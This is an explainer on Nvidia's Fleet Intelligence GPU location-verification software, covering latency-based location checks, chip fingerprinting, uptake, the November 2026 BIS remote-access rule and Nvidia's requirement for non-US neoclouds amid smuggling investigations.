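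A reply in 30 milliseconds could come from chips in Shenzhen or from chips in Kuala Lumpur behind a busy network. A chip can look farther away than it is because cables rarely run in straight lines, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. A delay check can therefore confirm that a chip is close to a server. It can't prove on its own that a chip is in China, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

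*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes using several servers around the world and combining their distance limits to narrow down a chip's position. If a server in Kuala Lumpur also got a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 km of that city, which rules out Singapore.

A server far from a chip may not be able to rule out other locations. A server in California, for example, would be more than 10,000 km from both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Because Shenzhen is nearer, any reply from Kuala Lumpur would take long enough to have come from Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near the countries where diversion is most likely.

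The check also has to establish which chip is replying. Timing shows how near the responding device is, and attestation identifies it as a particular GPU. If the GPU signs a fresh challenge and the server times that signed answer, both results apply to the same GPU. If the system times an ordinary message from the host machine and runs attestation separately, the link between the GPU and the measured distance is weaker. Nvidia's published description of the attestation process doesn't mention timing the GPU's reply.

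### How well it might work in practice

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of this kind of check at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from Tech Times. That distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the reply time, so good results depend on a nearby server and a fast, direct connection to it.

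That would be precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, the main question for export enforcement. It would not reliably distinguish between neighboring data centers, or between Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the strait. If a license names a specific building, BIS would still need an inspection or other evidence to confirm that the chips are there.

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has run successfully on H100 chips, which is some evidence that the method can work in practice. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, so the result suggests that delay checks can work on older chips even though Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest them. But Avellar and Grunewald give no accuracy figures for the prototype, and running a demonstration is much easier than running a service that covers hundreds of thousands of GPUs on networks of very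 different quality.

The cost estimates that CSIS cites also have less support than they seem to. Avellar and Grunewald give the same figures for firmware and servers, but attribute them to a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald works. The matching figures therefore appear to come from a single estimate. How much the location check can prove will depend largely on the number and placement of the servers, but Avellar and Grunewald don't say how many the money would pay for, and Nvidia gave no number for its own network when it launched the service.

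Security is harder to estimate. A determined chip holder may be able to falsify or withhold the data a location check depends on. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has.

One proposal is to identify GPUs by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by stored keys. In a test on 24 rented H200s, a program that measured these differences matched single readings to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When it used the better match from two readings, it was right every time.

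This is promising, especially for Hopper chips, but far from a usable location check. Each reading took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, longer than the minimum round-trip time between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize that the timing must be consistent, but they don't report how much it varied. Their method also requires recording each chip's fingerprint before it is sold, and it is too late to do that for GPUs already abroad.

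Perfect security may be the wrong standard for these systems. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they should aim to make tampering evident, as international nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible. By that standard, Fleet Intelligence would be valuable if failed checks and missing machines reliably led to follow-up, even if some smugglers could defeat the software.

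Avellar and Grunewald suggest a follow-up that doesn't depend on software. When asked, owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a few randomly chosen chips, identified by serial number, to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would check them and send them back. Data centers already routinely remove faulty GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing, so they expect a small program of returns to add little disruption. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, though.

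A correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Customers of a data center in Kuala Lumpur may connect from anywhere, including Shenzhen, and its GPUs would pass every location check while working for them. An investigator would need the data center's customer records to detect this use.

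## Whether voluntary use is enough

Location software can't help investigators find machines that don't run it. The software Nvidia announced in December 2025 was optional for customers, and someone who has smuggled H200s into Shenzhen won't install it. The case for optional software therefore depends on enough honest operators using it to show where their chips are, so that investigators can spend their time on the rest.

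### How far optional use narrows the search

Suppose 100 companies in one country run Nvidia GPUs, five of them divert chips, and none of those five installs the software. The benefit to investigators then depends on how many of the other 95 install it.

| Honest companies that enroll | Companies left to check | Share of those that divert chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% |
| 30 | 70 | 7% |
| 90 | 10 | 50% |

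Investigators gain almost nothing from 30 enrollments, but with 90, about half of their visits should find a diverter. Some honest companies will always stay out, either because their data centers have no outside connection or because they don't want to send operating data to a supplier.

The example also assumes that a company enrolls all of its machines or none. A careful smuggler would enroll the machines it keeps and leave out the ones it moves, and so would look like one of the honest companies. Investigators could catch this by comparing enrollments with sales. If a company bought 2,000 GPUs and its signed inventory lists 1,400, they could ask about the other 600. Nvidia could make this comparison for its direct customers, because it has both sets of records. For chips sold through distributors and small resellers, it would also need those sellers' records.

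Uptake still looks low. By the end of November 2026, about six months after the general release, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the millions of data center GPUs Nvidia has sold. Nvidia hasn't said how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States. The alleged Super Micro scheme alone could have involved nearly as many GPUs, about 88,000, if it included about 11,000 servers with the usual eight GPUs each.

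Nvidia defends the design by saying that customers keep complete control of their systems, according to the investor site Parameter. That is reassuring for a bank or a hospital, but complete control also lets a smuggler switch the agent off.

### From opt-in to requirement

Nvidia at first presented the software as a fleet monitor. In December 2025, it did not formally confirm that the software could locate a chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Bot Mutiny reports that MIT Technology Review asked about the software's uses in October 2026. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

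By then, Nvidia may already have been making the software less optional. On November 6, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Nvidia was not immediately available for comment. A provider that refused to register might still be able to buy the chips from a distributor.

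Pressure on the company then rose sharply. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips, had smuggled GPUs into China. News reports revealed a past relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board forced him to resign in mid-November and reinstated him 11 days later.

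The government also tightened the rules. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, BIS made two changes that matter here:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
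- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with US headquarters or a US parent company, if the exporter reports the transaction.

The first change addresses remote use by Chinese customers, which location checks can't detect. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, if these are the points BIS normally uses to rate chips. Data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027.

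The second change gives many foreign buyers a reason to accept tracking, since a company applying for a license would want some evidence that its existing chips are where they should be. But BIS does not mention location checks in its summary of the rule, so it is unclear whether running Fleet Intelligence would help an application.

Richard Rudometkin is vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the licensing rules added "an entirely new layer of compliance" for customers who had already passed background checks, and he worried about delays and about "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approved. This is only one seller's view, but it suggests that a license requirement could increase enrollment more than free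 temperature monitoring has.

Nvidia may also have gone further than the rule requires. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites a report that the company told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Such a halt would hurt vetted customers as much as smugglers, so avoiding one would be another reason to accept a location check.

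On November 30, Nvidia announced that it "will require" neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The requirement appeared under a heading about combating smuggling and diversion. Nvidia also said it would continue to check products at customers' sites after shipment, and it created the post of chief compliance officer.

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee three days later. House investigators had already questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours that week (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". This claim was much more direct than any the company had been willing to make in the fall.

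Some senators accused Huang of lying about Nvidia's chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies like Nvidia could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

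Huang conceded to Scott that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. He also acknowledged in writing that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government needed to work together on it.

He also defended the company's past sales, saying he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements describe what people at Nvidia believed, not where the chips went. A dated record of chip locations, collected while Megaspeed was still buying, might have given investigators firmer evidence if Megaspeed had enrolled all its machines.

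### What the November announcement left open

Nvidia didn't say when the requirement starts or list the chips it covers. If neoclouds only have to enroll new purchases, the H100s and H200s already in their racks will stay outside the system. If they have to enroll all their chips, Nvidia will receive telemetry from many Hopper chips that Fleet Intelligence can't attest.

The word "require" is hard to interpret without a penalty. Nvidia could withhold partner status, refuse new orders or end technical support, and these would have very different effects on a company that already has all the GPUs it wants. Refusing new orders is probably the strongest threat while chips are scarce. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia already asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before allocating GPUs, and that it can take chips back if a data center falls behind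 schedule. Nvidia declined to comment on that report and has not published the terms. If the report is accurate, the customer lists would help show who is using the chips, which location checks do not show.

It is also unclear what BIS will see. Nvidia describes customers using the service to verify their products for audits, so BIS would presumably see a report when it asks for one. Nvidia has not said whether it would alert BIS if 500 GPUs in Johor stopped reporting, or whether an operator subject to the requirement could still withdraw machines from the service. Huang promised the Senate that Nvidia would share information with the government, but he didn't connect that promise to Fleet Intelligence data.

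Nvidia has chosen a sensible place to start, since neoclouds buy in bulk and rent to strangers, but even a strict version of the requirement would leave out many buyers. The defendants in the Florida case allegedly used a fake realty company in Tampa, which is neither foreign nor a neocloud. Universities, telephone companies and ordinary businesses that run their own GPUs also seem to fall outside the requirement, and a smuggler could pose as one of these.

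### Did Nvidia reverse itself?

The November requirement seems hard to reconcile with Reber's August 2025 blog post. The table compares the controls he rejected with the two versions of the program that followed.

| | August 2025: what Nvidia rejected | December 2025: opt-in service | November 2026: requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software | Kill switches and controls built into the chip | Software that the operator installs | The same software |
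| Who decides on its use | Someone other than the owner | The customer | Nvidia for non-US neoclouds, the customer elsewhere |
| Can it disable a chip? | Yes | No | No such feature announced |
| Who sees the data | Not specified, since the objection was to outside control | The operator and Nvidia | The operator and Nvidia, with reports available for BIS audits |

One reading is that Nvidia reversed itself. In August 2025 it warned that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology, and 15 months later it ordered some foreign customers to run software that can help establish where their chips are. The change in the software's stated purpose supports this reading. Nvidia advertised it as a health monitor in December 2025, would not say in the fall of 2026 whether it could prevent smuggling, and by that December was presenting it to the Senate as a way to do so. If Foster's account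 of private assurances is true, Nvidia had known for some time that it could do more than it said in public.

The table better supports the other reading, that Nvidia still objects to hardware controls and remote shutdown but no longer lets some buyers choose whether to use the software. Reber endorsed monitoring software in the same post in which he attacked kill switches, and Nvidia has since announced nothing that would let it stop a GPU. Its reported right to take chips back would come from a contract, and someone would have to collect them in person.

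This second reading is more accurate, but it understates the concession. Reber had endorsed such software only where the user knows and consents. A neocloud in Jakarta will know about Fleet Intelligence, but its consent won't mean much if refusing means losing access to the chips its business depends on. Nvidia has therefore dropped one argument it could have used against a legal mandate for location checks, while keeping its arguments against a kill switch.

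The timing suggests that Nvidia did this under pressure, though not only because of the scandal. The reported partner condition came before Huang's resignation and the BIS rule, so the company had apparently begun to tighten its terms by early November. It may have seen the rule coming, or hoped that its own program would weaken the case for the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's release is consistent with the second possibility, since the company supports legislation to give the remote access rules a firmer legal basis but on smuggling offers only to work with Congress and the administration.

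A company program has advantages over a law. Nvidia can start now, while the bill's first requirements would probably not apply until the end of 2027, and it can update its software without waiting for new regulations. But Nvidia can also exempt a large customer or drop the requirement when Congress loses interest, and outsiders might never find out. It would be policing companies it earns money from, and it has no authority over buyers of other companies' chips. A law could also require reports of unresponsive chips, as the March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would have done. Nvidia has not announced such a requirement for neoclouds or for itself.
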